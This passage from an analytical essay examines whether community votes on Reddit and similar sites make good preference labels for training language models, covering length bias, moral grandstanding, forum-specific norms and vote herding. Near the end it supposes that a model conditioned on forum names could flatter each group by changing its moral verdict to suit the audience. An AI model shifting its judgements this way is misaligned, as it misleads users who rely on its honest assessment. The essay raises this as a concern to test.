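| More upvotes wins (Askell and colleagues, Reddit) | A over B, A over C, C over B | Loses both of its pairs |
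| Logarithmic label (Askell and colleagues, Stack Exchange) | A gets 8, C gets 7, B gets 6 | Loses both of its pairs |
| Higher score, posted within an hour (Gao and colleagues) | A over C | Drops out |
| Higher score despite later posting (Stanford) | A over C | Drops out |
| Reward of 10 for any positive total (Snell and colleagues) | All three get 10 | Equals A and C |

Askell and colleagues draw only one pair from each thread, so the first two rows show the possibilities. If the asker accepted B on Stack Exchange, its label would rise to 7. B would then tie with C, the joke, and that pair would disappear, but B would still rank below the condemnation.

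Stanford's rule labels A as preferred to C because A was posted an hour later and still scored higher. B was posted last and scored lowest, so the rule discards both pairs that include it. That is fairer to B than labeling it as worse, but the reward model learns nothing from it. Following the advice to keep only pairs with a twofold lead would also remove the pair of A and C, since A's score of 240 is only 1.6 times C's 150, and the thread would supply no labels.

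The timing rule also means that the last comment on a page can only win pairs and the first can only lose them. If careful answers take longer to write and tend to appear late, the rule would mark them as worse less often than quick reactions. But it can't correct for what voters like. If B had been posted at 8:00, before the other two, it would have lost to both, and less time on the page could not explain its lower score.

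### Longer answers

A reward model can also learn to reward length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, with preference labels based on upvotes. The longer answer was the preferred one in 59.6% of pairs. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, because they can contain more information.

Other preference labels also tend to favour longer answers. In the same study, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in a dataset with human labels and 63.1% in one with automatically generated labels. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, found that preferred answers were longer on average in all four datasets they examined, two labelled by people and two by a language model. The link between length and votes seems weaker on Reddit,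 where Gao and colleagues could pick the higher-scored reply from length alone only 53.1% of the time.

Training can exaggerate a modest advantage for longer answers. In a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes, Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward and length among eight answers to the same question (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The model most easily learned pairs in which the longer answer had won, and its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. This fits Askell and colleagues' suspicion that training on comparisons alone had taught their models trivial features such as length.

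Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 59% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the vote-based reward. By this test, the votes added nothing beyond what a length target provided. But the judges may also have favoured length, so a breakdown of the reward scores is better evidence about the votes. About 53% of the gain in reward on Stack Exchange came from something other than length, compared with only 2% for the dataset with human labels. Part of that difference probably arose because the Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit before training.

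One remedy is to balance the data, which the team did by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers had won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9% but removed nearly all the correlation with length. A language model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them to the longer ones 57% of the time.

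Another remedy adds pairs that match a losing answer with an answer to a different question and label the relevant one as better. It raised accuracy to 72.6% and lowered the correlation to 0.37, but the final answers stayed just as long. Neither remedy solved the problem on every dataset. On the dataset with automatic labels, most of the correlation remained after balancing.

For moral questions, a preference for longer answers could favour careful judgement, since weighing both sides usually takes more words than condemning one. Balancing the data by length would then remove this accidental advantage. But a model that had learned only to score longer answers higher would also rate a long-winded condemnation above a concise discussion of both sides. A fair test of whether votes favour moral display would therefore have to compare answers of similar length.

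### Labels from language models

Leading developers disclose too little about their preference data for outsiders to tell how much they still relied on vote-labelled pairs in 2025 and 2026. Published work shows that labelling by a language model was a well-established alternative by 2024. None of the four datasets that Hauptvogel and colleagues used that year relied on votes. The two labelled by a language model both came from a collection in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions.

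Labels from models such as GPT-4 weaken the main argument for votes, which was their low price. A developer can also define what counts as better and apply that standard to its own model's answers, whereas Reddit votes exist only for what users posted. But a GPT-4 label records another model's judgement rather than the preference of someone who needed the answer.

Votes are still useful for studying how preferences differ between groups. For example, the ComPO method adapts a model to the preferences of particular Reddit communities. Chatbot companies can also collect votes on their own models' answers through thumbs-up ratings from users.

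## The objection that votes reward moral display

A reward model trained on votes can learn to favour long answers. Developers can at least measure length and correct for it. Moral display is harder to measure, and on the applause view voters favour that too. The objection to training on their votes has four premises:

1. People who write about right and wrong in public write partly for an audience.
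2. Voters reward moral display more than careful judgement.
3. Choosing text by score therefore raises the share of display in the data.
4. A model trained on that data reproduces the display.

The argument depends only on a tendency at each step, so it can hold even if some people condemn without showing off. A slight tendency among voters could still matter if training amplifies it.

### Who holds the premises

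Descartes already thought that people who wish to appear virtuous show more indignation than people who are virtuous, as *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* recounts. The fullest modern account of moral grandstanding comes from the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*. They count moral talk as grandstanding only if the desire to impress is a significant motive, and they test for this by asking whether the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody was impressed. The speaker need not be aware of the desire, and Tosi and Warmke suspect that most grandstanders believe what they say.

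They also say that grandstanders tend to repeat condemnations others have already made, make ever stronger claims to outdo each other, find moral problems where there are none, exaggerate their emotions, and dismiss opponents as not worth arguing with. In the thread about padded expenses, answer A's line that anyone who keeps quiet is an accomplice could be an attempt to sound stricter than everybody else, or simply what its writer thinks.

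Flowerree and Satta (2024), in *Moral Grandstanding and Norms of Moral Discourse*, argue that people generally can't recognise grandstanding reliably. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that readers tend to see more outrage in other people's messages than the writers felt. Neither point weakens the objection, which is about moral display rather than the writers' motives or feelings.

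Psychological research on online outrage links feedback to what people write. In *Moral outrage in the digital age* (2017), Crockett suggested that digital media may reduce the personal drawbacks of expressing outrage and increase its personal benefits. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, later analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Its statistical model predicted that a user whose outrage received twice as many likes and shares would express 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. This effect is small, but users with a longer history on the site, in whom it was weaker, may have done most of their learning before the study began.

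The same team states that outrage attracts especially high feedback, which is close to the claim about voters. But that feedback was likes and shares on Twitter, not Reddit votes, and outrage could attract more of it than the average tweet without attracting more than careful judgement does. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) found in *The Language of Approval* that tentative wording lowers a Reddit post's chance of a high score, though they did not examine moral posts separately.

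Developers who train on votes already accept a general version of the last premise, since selecting data would be pointless if models didn't pick up its features. It doesn't follow that models pick up moral display in particular. None of these writers combines all four premises. Tosi and Warmke worry about free expression, the psychologists study users, and neither group discusses training data. Another author may have made the whole argument, but supplying one premise doesn't commit any of these writers to the others.

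### What one vote count mixes together

An examiner who marks an essay can give reasons that the student can dispute, but a site records only whether a vote was up or down. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat a Reddit score as a sign of the community's approval, which does not guarantee accuracy or quality.

An upvote may not even express approval. McDonald, in *Please Like This Paper*, finds no stable meaning in the Facebook "like". Someone may "like" a post that quotes a politician's offensive remark because they are glad a friend exposed it. People also "like" news of a death. McDonald concludes that the click is a social gesture, much like a nod, and notes that many people give it to friends out of obligation without really reading the post. Hayes, Carr and Wohn, in *One Click, Many Meanings*, similarly conclude from focus groups and interviews that such clicks may reveal as much about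 the relationship between two people as about the content.

This account fits Facebook better than Reddit, where most voters don't know the writer and can use a down arrow to disapprove. Friendship therefore matters less on Reddit, but agreement may matter more. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a forum whose rules ask users to vote based on something other than agreement, but one user it quotes said he usually upvoted opinions he agreed with. Many voters never saw the reminder of this rule because Reddit's redesigned site and its app didn't display it.

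A vote may also reflect the voter's guess about what other people think. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political forums on Reddit. Members said they were less likely to upvote a post that expressed their own opinion when they believed most of the forum disagreed with it. Agreement alone can't explain the difference, because they shared the post's opinion in both cases.

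An invented breakdown of the expenses thread illustrates the problem. For simplicity, suppose nobody downvoted and each voter had a single motive.

| Answer | Agreement | Amusement | Sympathy | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, condemns | 165 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 240 |
| B, weighs both sides | 10 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 60 |
| C, jokes | 5 | 140 | 5 | 0 | 150 |

B has the lowest score, even though 45 people found it useful and only 20 found A useful. A developer can't learn this from the totals, because other breakdowns would produce the same scores, including one in which all 240 of A's voters found it useful. Votes also count equally, whether a reader smiled at the joke or avoided a serious mistake because of B, so mild approval from many people outweighs substantial help to a few.

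### The arithmetic of selection

How far a preference for display would change the training data depends on how closely display and score go together. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a correlation of r. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, then

display = r × score + e

where e is the part of display that has nothing to do with the score, and averages zero. A developer who keeps the top 10% by score sets the cut-off at 1.282 standard deviations above the average. The texts beyond it have an average score of 1.755, which is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share of texts kept (0.10). Their average display is therefore 1.755r, or 0.35 standard deviations if r is 0.2.

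With that correlation, about 64% of the kept texts would contain more display than the average text in the original pool, up from 50% before filtering. The share of texts from the pool's top tenth for display would grow proportionally more, from 10% to about 17%.

For a preference pair, only the order of the two scores matters. If a developer picks two texts at random, the one with the higher score also has more display with probability

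1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 0.56 when r is 0.2. Display would then be on the winning side in 56 pairs out of 100, when chance alone would put it there in 50. The table gives the effect for three correlations, with the rise in average display in standard deviations.

| Correlation r | Rise, top half kept | Rise, top 10% kept | Rise, top 1% kept | Chance that a pair's winner has more display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
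| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.63 |

These correlations are examples, not estimates. Real scores also aren't normally distributed, because a few texts collect enormous totals. This matters less than it might seem, because replacing the scores with their logarithms wouldn't change their order, so the filter would select the same texts. But r must then be the correlation with the log scores. The filter's effect on the data also doesn't depend on why the correlation exists. If voters prefer longer comments, and longer comments contain more condemnation, the filter will keep more condemnation even if no voter likes it.

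A weak correlation changes a filtered collection only slightly. Reinforcement learning can increase display much more, because it isn't limited to texts that people have already written. At r = 0.2, an answer with one standard deviation more display than its rival would win about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If nothing else explained the labels better, a reward model trained on them would therefore add about 0.23 for every standard deviation of display.

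Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. One standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities of the answers differ from the old, multiplied by a weight β. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If display in the starting model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this raises the average by

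0.23 / β

With β at 1, the rise is only 0.23, less than keeping the top 10% would produce. With β at 0.1, it is 2.3, and the average answer would contain more display than about 99% of the starting model's answers. Both cases would use the same labels, in which display wins only 56 pairs out of 100.

The objection's weakest assumption is that reward keeps rising steadily as moral display increases. Voters may tire of condemnation once it becomes extreme, and Goyal and colleagues found that toxic language lowers the odds of a high score. A reward model could learn this limit from enough examples, but its training data may contain few answers as extreme as those a language model can produce under strong optimisation. The reward model might also learn to predict votes from another feature, such as length, and give moral display no extra reward.

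### Replies to the objection

One reply is that display can accompany sound judgement. Tosi and Warmke accept that a grandstander may be right, and they warn against dismissing a claim because of the motive behind it. Suppose score correlated at 0.2 with display and at 0.3 with careful judgement. Keeping the top 10% by score would then raise average display by 0.35 standard deviations and average careful judgement by 0.53, and a developer might be content with that result.

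The objection therefore depends on its comparative claim about voters, and evidence that voters like display isn't enough to establish that claim. But the reply works less well for exaggeration than for emotion. Tosi and Warmke argue that when people compete for attention by making ever stronger claims, the resulting views are unlikely to be true.

Another reply is that outrage is sometimes the right response. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues note that it motivates people to punish wrongdoing, promotes cooperation and can start collective action. Wanting moral respect isn't always vain either. A review of Tosi and Warmke's book *Grandstanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people can want to be seen as decent without wanting to be seen as superior, and may have good reasons to value their peers' respect.

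This is a good reason not to aim for a model that never condemns anything. But a model might still learn emphatic condemnation as a general style and apply it to trivial matters. Tosi and Warmke give an example of a trivial matter from 2014, when the Republican strategist Karl Rove called it disrespectful of President Obama to salute two Marines while holding a coffee cup. The strength of the condemnation should fit the seriousness of the wrong, and a vote count doesn't record whether it does.

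Critics of the objection can also point out that most text isn't about morality. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 recorded snippets of conversation and 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts. People estimated that about 21.5% of their own conversations had moral content, so it is easy to overestimate how much of a collection the objection concerns. If 4.7% of a collection were moral text, and the most emphatic tenth of that moral text grew to 17% of it, the emphatic text would rise from about 0.5% to 0.8% of the whole collection.

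That reduces the effect on the average document, but much less on the answers the objection is about. When someone asks a model whether to report a colleague, its answer probably depends more on the moral discussions in its training data than on recipes. Everyday talk is also unrepresentative of the forums developers choose for preference pairs, since some of those forums exist for arguments and personal advice.

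### Results that would refute the premises

The claim about writers would be false if people condemned as much in private as in public and ignored feedback. The Twitter results are evidence that people do respond to feedback, and so are two experiments that the same team ran on a simulated version of the site, with 240 participants in total.

To test the claim that voters reward moral display, researchers would need to compare pairs of answers to the same question, where one answer emphasises condemnation and the other emphasises reasons. Both answers should reach the same verdict, have similar lengths and appear at the same time. If the answers that emphasise reasons scored at least as well on average, the claim would fail. The test should cover several kinds of issue, because *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) found that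 moral-emotional words on the Chinese site Weibo were associated with more reposts when the issue was misconduct by front-line officials, but fewer when it was gender-based violence.

Where moral display correlates with higher scores, filtering by score increases the proportion of display in the data, but a developer's other rules, such as Dolma's minimum length for comments, could cancel the effect. Comparing the amount of display in the original pool with the amount in the final dataset would show whether it increased.

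To test the claim about models, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on answers to the same moral questions, one on the highest-scored answers and the other on randomly chosen ones. If the first model showed no more moral display than the second when answering new moral questions, the claim would fail for that method of training. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison after post-training, because later labels could remove or enlarge a difference the votes had created.

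## The view that votes record the norms of one community

On the community view, a score records how one forum's readers judged a text written for that forum. If this is right, a score is good evidence of what the forum approves of, but poor evidence that the text is good in general. Zhao and colleagues reported that voters are reluctant to upvote unpopular opinions, so a score is also poor evidence of any one voter's private values.

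Some of the best support for this view comes from Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*. They took long threads from eight forums and trained a simple model of each forum's style, which kept about 850 common words and bits of jargon and replaced every other word with its part of speech. On all eight forums, threads typical of the forum's style tended to score higher, with rank correlations from 0.13 on r/fitness to 0.53 on r/politics. Closeness to the forum's usual topics had a near-zero or negative correlation with score.

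Few successful commenters repeated their success on another forum. Of 42 users with at least 100 comments scoring above 100 on one forum, only four had at least 50 comments scoring above 50 on another, though some may have spent most of their time on one forum. On r/changemyview, where users make moral arguments, the correlation between style and score was only 0.17. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the text of a thread included all its comments, and regulars may flock to popular threads and make the language there more typical.

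### Shared and local values

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (ICWSM 2026), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues studied what 80 popular forums reward. They sampled 16,000 comments with scores in their forum's top 5%, taking 100 per forum from 2016 and 100 from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the forum, and asked for up to three keywords explaining the high score. They grouped the keywords into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present.

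Humour was a value on all 80 forums in 2016 and on every forum except r/legaladvice in 2022. Being relatable was almost as widespread, and so was brevity in 2016. Most values, including inclusivity and resilience, appeared on 20 forums or fewer (47 values in 2016 and 49 in 2022). Some of the values closest to careful judgement, such as clarity and "critical perspective", appeared on 20 to 60 forums. Forum rules also seem to matter, since personal opinion and experience were not among the values of r/legaladvice or r/science, which both have rules against anecdotes.

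The list has no entry for moral display. The closest is probably "social commentary", which appeared on 43 forums in 2016 and 25 in 2022. It covers remarks about corruption, justice and fairness, but the label could apply to either a careful argument or an emphatic condemnation. The method also looked for values only in successful comments. If jokes are just as common among comments that nobody upvotes, humour does not explain the scores.

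Goyal and colleagues compared high and low scores when they tested existing automatic measures of good behaviour, combining ratings for supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one. On 76% of the forums with a statistically significant result in 2016, and 82% in 2022, comments with higher ratings were less likely to score in the top 5%. r/science was one of the few exceptions in 2016, with a strong link in the other direction. Someone who disagrees politely and with good reasons would rate low on agreement, so these results aren't evidence that voters dislike careful judgement.

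The team also concluded that the measures missed an average of 82% of the values. They counted a value as captured if at least a quarter of the comments showing it had a combined rating more than one standard deviation above average. Only 14 values passed in 2016 and 10 in 2022. This test is hard for common values to pass, because only about 16% of comments would be above the cut-off if the ratings followed a bell curve. About half of the 2016 comments were humorous, so even if every comment above the cut-off were humorous, less than a third of the humorous comments would be above it. It is safer to conclude that kindness and politeness are a small part of what forums reward.

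### Predicting a forum's approval

If votes reflect each forum's own norms, a model trained on one forum should predict that forum's votes better than a model trained on many. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 forums about games, science, general questions, advice and politics. Half of the comments from each forum had scores in that forum's top 5%, and half had scores below its 70th percentile. The table shows how often each method ranks a random high-scored comment above a random low-scored one. Guessing would get 50%.

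| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT (a small text classifier), one model per forum | 74% |
| ModernBERT, one model for all 15 forums | 73% |
| Gemma 3, a small language model trained on the task, with the forum's description and the parent comment | 71% |
| The same model with the comment alone | 65% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the forum's description and the parent comment | 62% |
| DialogRPT, the earlier model trained on Reddit votes | 59% |
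| GPT-4o, prompted with the comment alone | 58% |
| Ranking comments from least to most toxic | 45% |

Separate models scored only one point higher than the pooled model, a small gain given that scores typically varied by four points between forums. But each separate model was trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled model on about 60,000, so a comment from the same forum helped far more than one from elsewhere. The pooled model may have come so close because users of different forums share many tastes, or because a comment's wording often reveals its forum. Even the best method ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly, although the test left out the middling comments, which would have been hardest to classify. A single score is therefore a noisy record of a forum's norms, or at least of those a model can detect from the text.

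With basic prompts, the language models rejected more than 80% of the comments the forums had approved of. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short jokes and casual swearing. On r/AskHistorians, it overrated answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Prompts that asked for reasoning or supplied a list of human values cut the rate of wrongful rejections by nearly 30 percentage points.

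Part of the gap between prompted and trained models may come from the design of the test. The question in the basic prompt was whether a comment was in the forum's top 5%. Half of the test comments were, but a model answering it literally should have rejected most of them. The language models also gave yes-or-no answers, while ModernBERT gave graded probabilities, which the measure in the table usually favours.

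Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comments they studied date from 2016 and 2017, that they ignored when each comment was posted and where it appeared in the thread, and that they ran each language model only once. They add that newer models might do better. They prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, which were not among the strongest models of 2026.

### Local norms as a general standard

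The main difficulty for a developer is that pooling forums turns local norms into a general standard. Suppose that on a forum for managers, the condemnation of padded expenses (answer A) beats the careful answer (B) in 80% of pairs, while on a forum for junior staff it wins only 30%. If the managers' forum supplies three pairs for every one from the other, A wins 67.5% of the pooled pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts A's reward above B's by

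ln(0.675 / 0.325) = 0.73

If a separate reward model were fitted to each forum, A's lead would be 1.39 among managers and −0.85 among junior staff. The pooled reward model understates the managers' preference and reverses the junior staff's. An assistant trained with it would give everyone the answer that managers like, and its training data would not identify that answer as the managers' preference.

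Who votes therefore matters. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures for 2016 in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. The users who vote may differ from Reddit users as a whole.

The standard can also affect writers who have never used Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher on average. The probability the classifier assigned to an article being good text was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely rural county scored about seven points lower than one in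 an entirely urban county, other things being equal. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling the length added nine points, and using "I" or "you" subtracted five. Advice such as "I would speak to him first" would lose points for its pronoun, even if it was well reasoned. The classifier gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, so it seems to score the kind of writing rather than its accuracy.

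It is unclear how much of this is due to voters. Only a third of the classifier's examples of good text came from OpenWebText, and 1% of the sites in that collection supplied 75% of its documents, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*. Professional journalists wrote much of the prose that the classifier learned from, although Reddit users chose the links.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. They identified it in 2,684 of the 8 million documents in OpenWebText, or 0.03%. In collections that didn't rely on votes, the share ranged from well below this to several times higher. They also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep pages in the mainstream English associated with white Americans than pages in African American Language.

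Five of the 16 filters were trained on text that Reddit votes helped to select, including DataComp-LM's classifier, whose training data included ELI5 answers. At least four of these five followed the general pattern, because two of the three exceptions were filters modelled on Wikipedia alone. But most of the other filters also followed it, including those for toxicity and for English, which suggests that votes are not the main cause.

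The labels for African American Language were also unreliable. Deas and colleagues assigned them with a program developed on tweets. In C4, another web collection, three speakers of the variety confirmed its features in only 31% of the documents that the program rated 80% to 90% likely to contain it. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The filter test used pages rated at least 80% likely, so some of the pages that the filters marked down may have been junk.

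### Training with the forum's name

One reply is that developers needn't pool the norms. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, kept each vote linked to its forum. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 forums and divided the forums into five groups. The forums in each group covered related subjects but differed in their norms or specialties. They applied Stanford's timing rule and kept only pairs in which one response scored at least twice as high as the other.

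The change to the training is small. The team wrote the forum's name, such as r/Conservative, in front of each question, then used Direct Preference Optimization. An answer's reward is then

β log [p(answer | forum, question) / p₀(answer | forum, question)]

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the starting model, and β a constant. Because the forum is part of the condition, the condemnation can earn a higher reward than the careful answer under one name and a lower reward under another.

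Kumar and colleagues first checked whether the forum's name helped ordinary reward models predict which comment had won. They then trained language models with and without it and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes on that forum. The last column of the table shows how often an answer written under a random forum's name beat one written under the right name.

| Forums | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name | Wins over training without names | Wins of a random name over the right one |
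|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 56% | 44% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62% | 44% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 57% | 48% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55% | 46% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 60% | 41% |

The forum's name improved prediction by at most 1.2 points. The team suspects that the name is often redundant because the question reveals the forum, and the name did help more when the forum was hard to guess. The wrong name did the most harm in politics, which fits the community view. But these win rates rely on GPT-4's guesses about upvotes, and its successor GPT-4o was not much better than chance at a similar task in VASTU. However, comparing two answers may be easier than judging one comment alone.

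Human raters compared pairs of answers for eight forums and guessed which would get more upvotes. They chose the answer from the model trained with forum names 46.5% of the time and the answer from the model trained without them 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, and results for the history forums were mixed. The researchers couldn't recruit enough members of each forum, so they looked for people who resembled the members. Only 58% of the raters used the forum at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes before rating. Because the raters were predicting votes, the result doesn't show that anyone found the answers more useful.

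Forum names therefore seem to help a little, and they prevent the reversal in the example of managers and junior staff. They can't fix a filter like WebText's, which outputs pages without forum names. Using forum names also means assuming that each forum's members agree. Kumar and colleagues had to assume this because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, and they warn that the answers may leave out the views of members who dissent.

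A model that succeeds at this may also flatter each group. Asked about the padded expenses under the managers' forum, it would condemn the colleague and anyone who keeps quiet. Under the junior staff's forum, it might advise minding one's own business on the same facts. Kumar and colleagues and the VASTU team both warn of echo chambers, but neither measured whether their models tell groups what they want to hear. A simple test would be to ask a model the same moral question under many forum names and record whether its verdict changes or only its tone and vocabulary.

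Some adaptation is harmless, since an answer can use a forum's jargon and still raise considerations its members would rather ignore. Kumar and colleagues suggest combining forum names with methods that present several points of view and let users control the personalisation. But users of a general assistant mostly don't name a forum when they ask for advice, so the developer still has to pick a default. Vote counts can't justify picking r/AskHistorians over a forum whose members mostly upvote jokes.

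## Whether voters read and judge what they vote on

On all three views, people upvote an answer because they read it and found it useful, stirring or suited to the forum. But they may also upvote it because its score is already high, because it comes first on the page, or because they liked the headline, and researchers have found evidence of each. An answer's position on the page seems to distort scores more than imitation of earlier votes does. Votes on unread links are mainly a problem for filters that select web pages.

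### One false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published the best-known experiment on imitation among voters in *Science* in 2013. Working with an unnamed news site much like Reddit, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups between December 2010 and May 2011. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they gave 4,049 comments an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

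A false upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive and raised the final score by 25% on average. That 25% is less than one point, since the comments received about three later ratings each (308,515 in total) and the average score can't have been much above 3. But MIT News reported that comments with a false upvote were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that false downvotes attracted further downvotes but also upvotes from users who apparently wanted to correct them, so the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. He also considers whether false upvotes only attracted users who were already more inclined to upvote. The researchers found little sign of this, and the same groups of users gave a higher proportion of upvotes than they otherwise would have, so he concludes that at least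 part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Imitation appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, general news or "fun". Many moral disputes would fall under politics or culture and society, so votes on moral answers may be less independent than votes on technical ones.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Their program randomly gave each post or comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote after a delay of up to an hour. It recorded the score four days later and subtracted its own vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reported the results for posts, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* added those for comments. The table gives the change in the average final score.

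| Texts | False upvote | False downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| 93,019 Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

The two sites ordered comments differently, which may explain the contrast. The unnamed site listed comments by time, so a false vote changed a comment's visible score but not its position. On Reddit, a vote also moves the comment, and one early downvote in a large thread may push it out of the 200 that readers see by default. The Reddit percentages are less certain than they look, because a few very large scores dominate the averages.

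These false votes were random, so copying them adds noise to the scores without favouring any kind of answer. Copying earlier votes would favour moral display only if condemnations tended to win the first genuine votes, perhaps because they are quick to write and read. Neither team tested whether condemnations tend to win those first votes.

### Votes on unopened links

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record the Reddit activity of 309 registered users for a year. The users voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. Almost a third of the voters opened fewer than one in five of the posts they voted on, and only about 17% opened at least four in five.

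The participants were volunteers. The extension recorded only their activity on Reddit, so some may have read an article elsewhere before they saw the link. But opening the comments counted as viewing the post, so the share who voted without opening the linked page may have been higher than 73%.

This is a serious weakness in a filter such as WebText's, which admitted a web page if a Reddit post linking to it had a score of at least 3. Stanford's documentation defines a Reddit score as 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. The 1 is the author's own vote, so a post needs only two more upvotes to reach 3. If each voter has a 73% chance of not having opened the post, and the two act independently, the chance that neither opened it is

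0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53

In about half of such cases, then, the person who posted the link would be the only one of the three who had seen the page, and may also have written it.

A vote from someone who read only the headline still carries some information, because the headline gives the subject and Reddit shows the linked site's name beside it. A voter who trusts the BBC can reasonably expect a readable article. But such a vote can't show whether an essay on a moral question weighs the other side, because the voter hasn't read the essay.

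People who vote on comments are more likely to have read what they vote on than people who vote on posts, because a comment's text normally appears beside its voting arrows. Preference pairs built from comments therefore rest on better-informed votes than WebText did. Glenski and colleagues recorded more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts, but their browser extension couldn't detect whether anyone read a comment to the end.

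### Position and a head start

Participants in the browsing study were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. The top post may have been better, so this doesn't isolate the effect of position.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, compared stories on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. He selected stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether a story started on the first or second page depended on how the other stories were doing at that moment. Stories that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

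Early votes also count for more in the ranking itself. In 2014, according to Stoddard, Reddit ordered the posts within a forum by

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age/750

where the age is in minutes. A rise from 1 to 2 is worth as much as being 226 minutes newer, or nearly four hours. A rise from 100 to 101 is worth about three minutes. This helps to explain how a single false upvote could make a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

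A ranking rule can create winners even if readers have no preferences. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) simulates users who react to content at random, so no item is better than another. When the simulation ranked items by popularity, the correlation between an item's early reactions and its later visibility reached 0.98 within the first 10 hours of the item's 72-hour life.

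To see how a head start grows, suppose two equally good answers appear under the same question, the second two hours after the first. The page gets 100 readers an hour for ten hours, and each answer gets an upvote from 10% of the people who read it. Nobody downvotes, and the totals leave out the authors' own votes.

| Assumption | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads every answer on the page | 100 | 80 |
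| 80% read the top answer and 30% the second | 80 | 24 |
| The same, but 12.5% of its readers upvote the top answer because they see that it leads | 100 | 24 |

The head start alone gives the earlier answer a modest lead. Ranking by score then increases that lead to more than three to one, and imitation increases it to more than four to one. In the thread about padded expenses, the condemnation outscored the careful answer four to one (240 to 60) after a three-hour head start. If voters there had similar reading habits, the two answers could have been equally popular with the people who read them.

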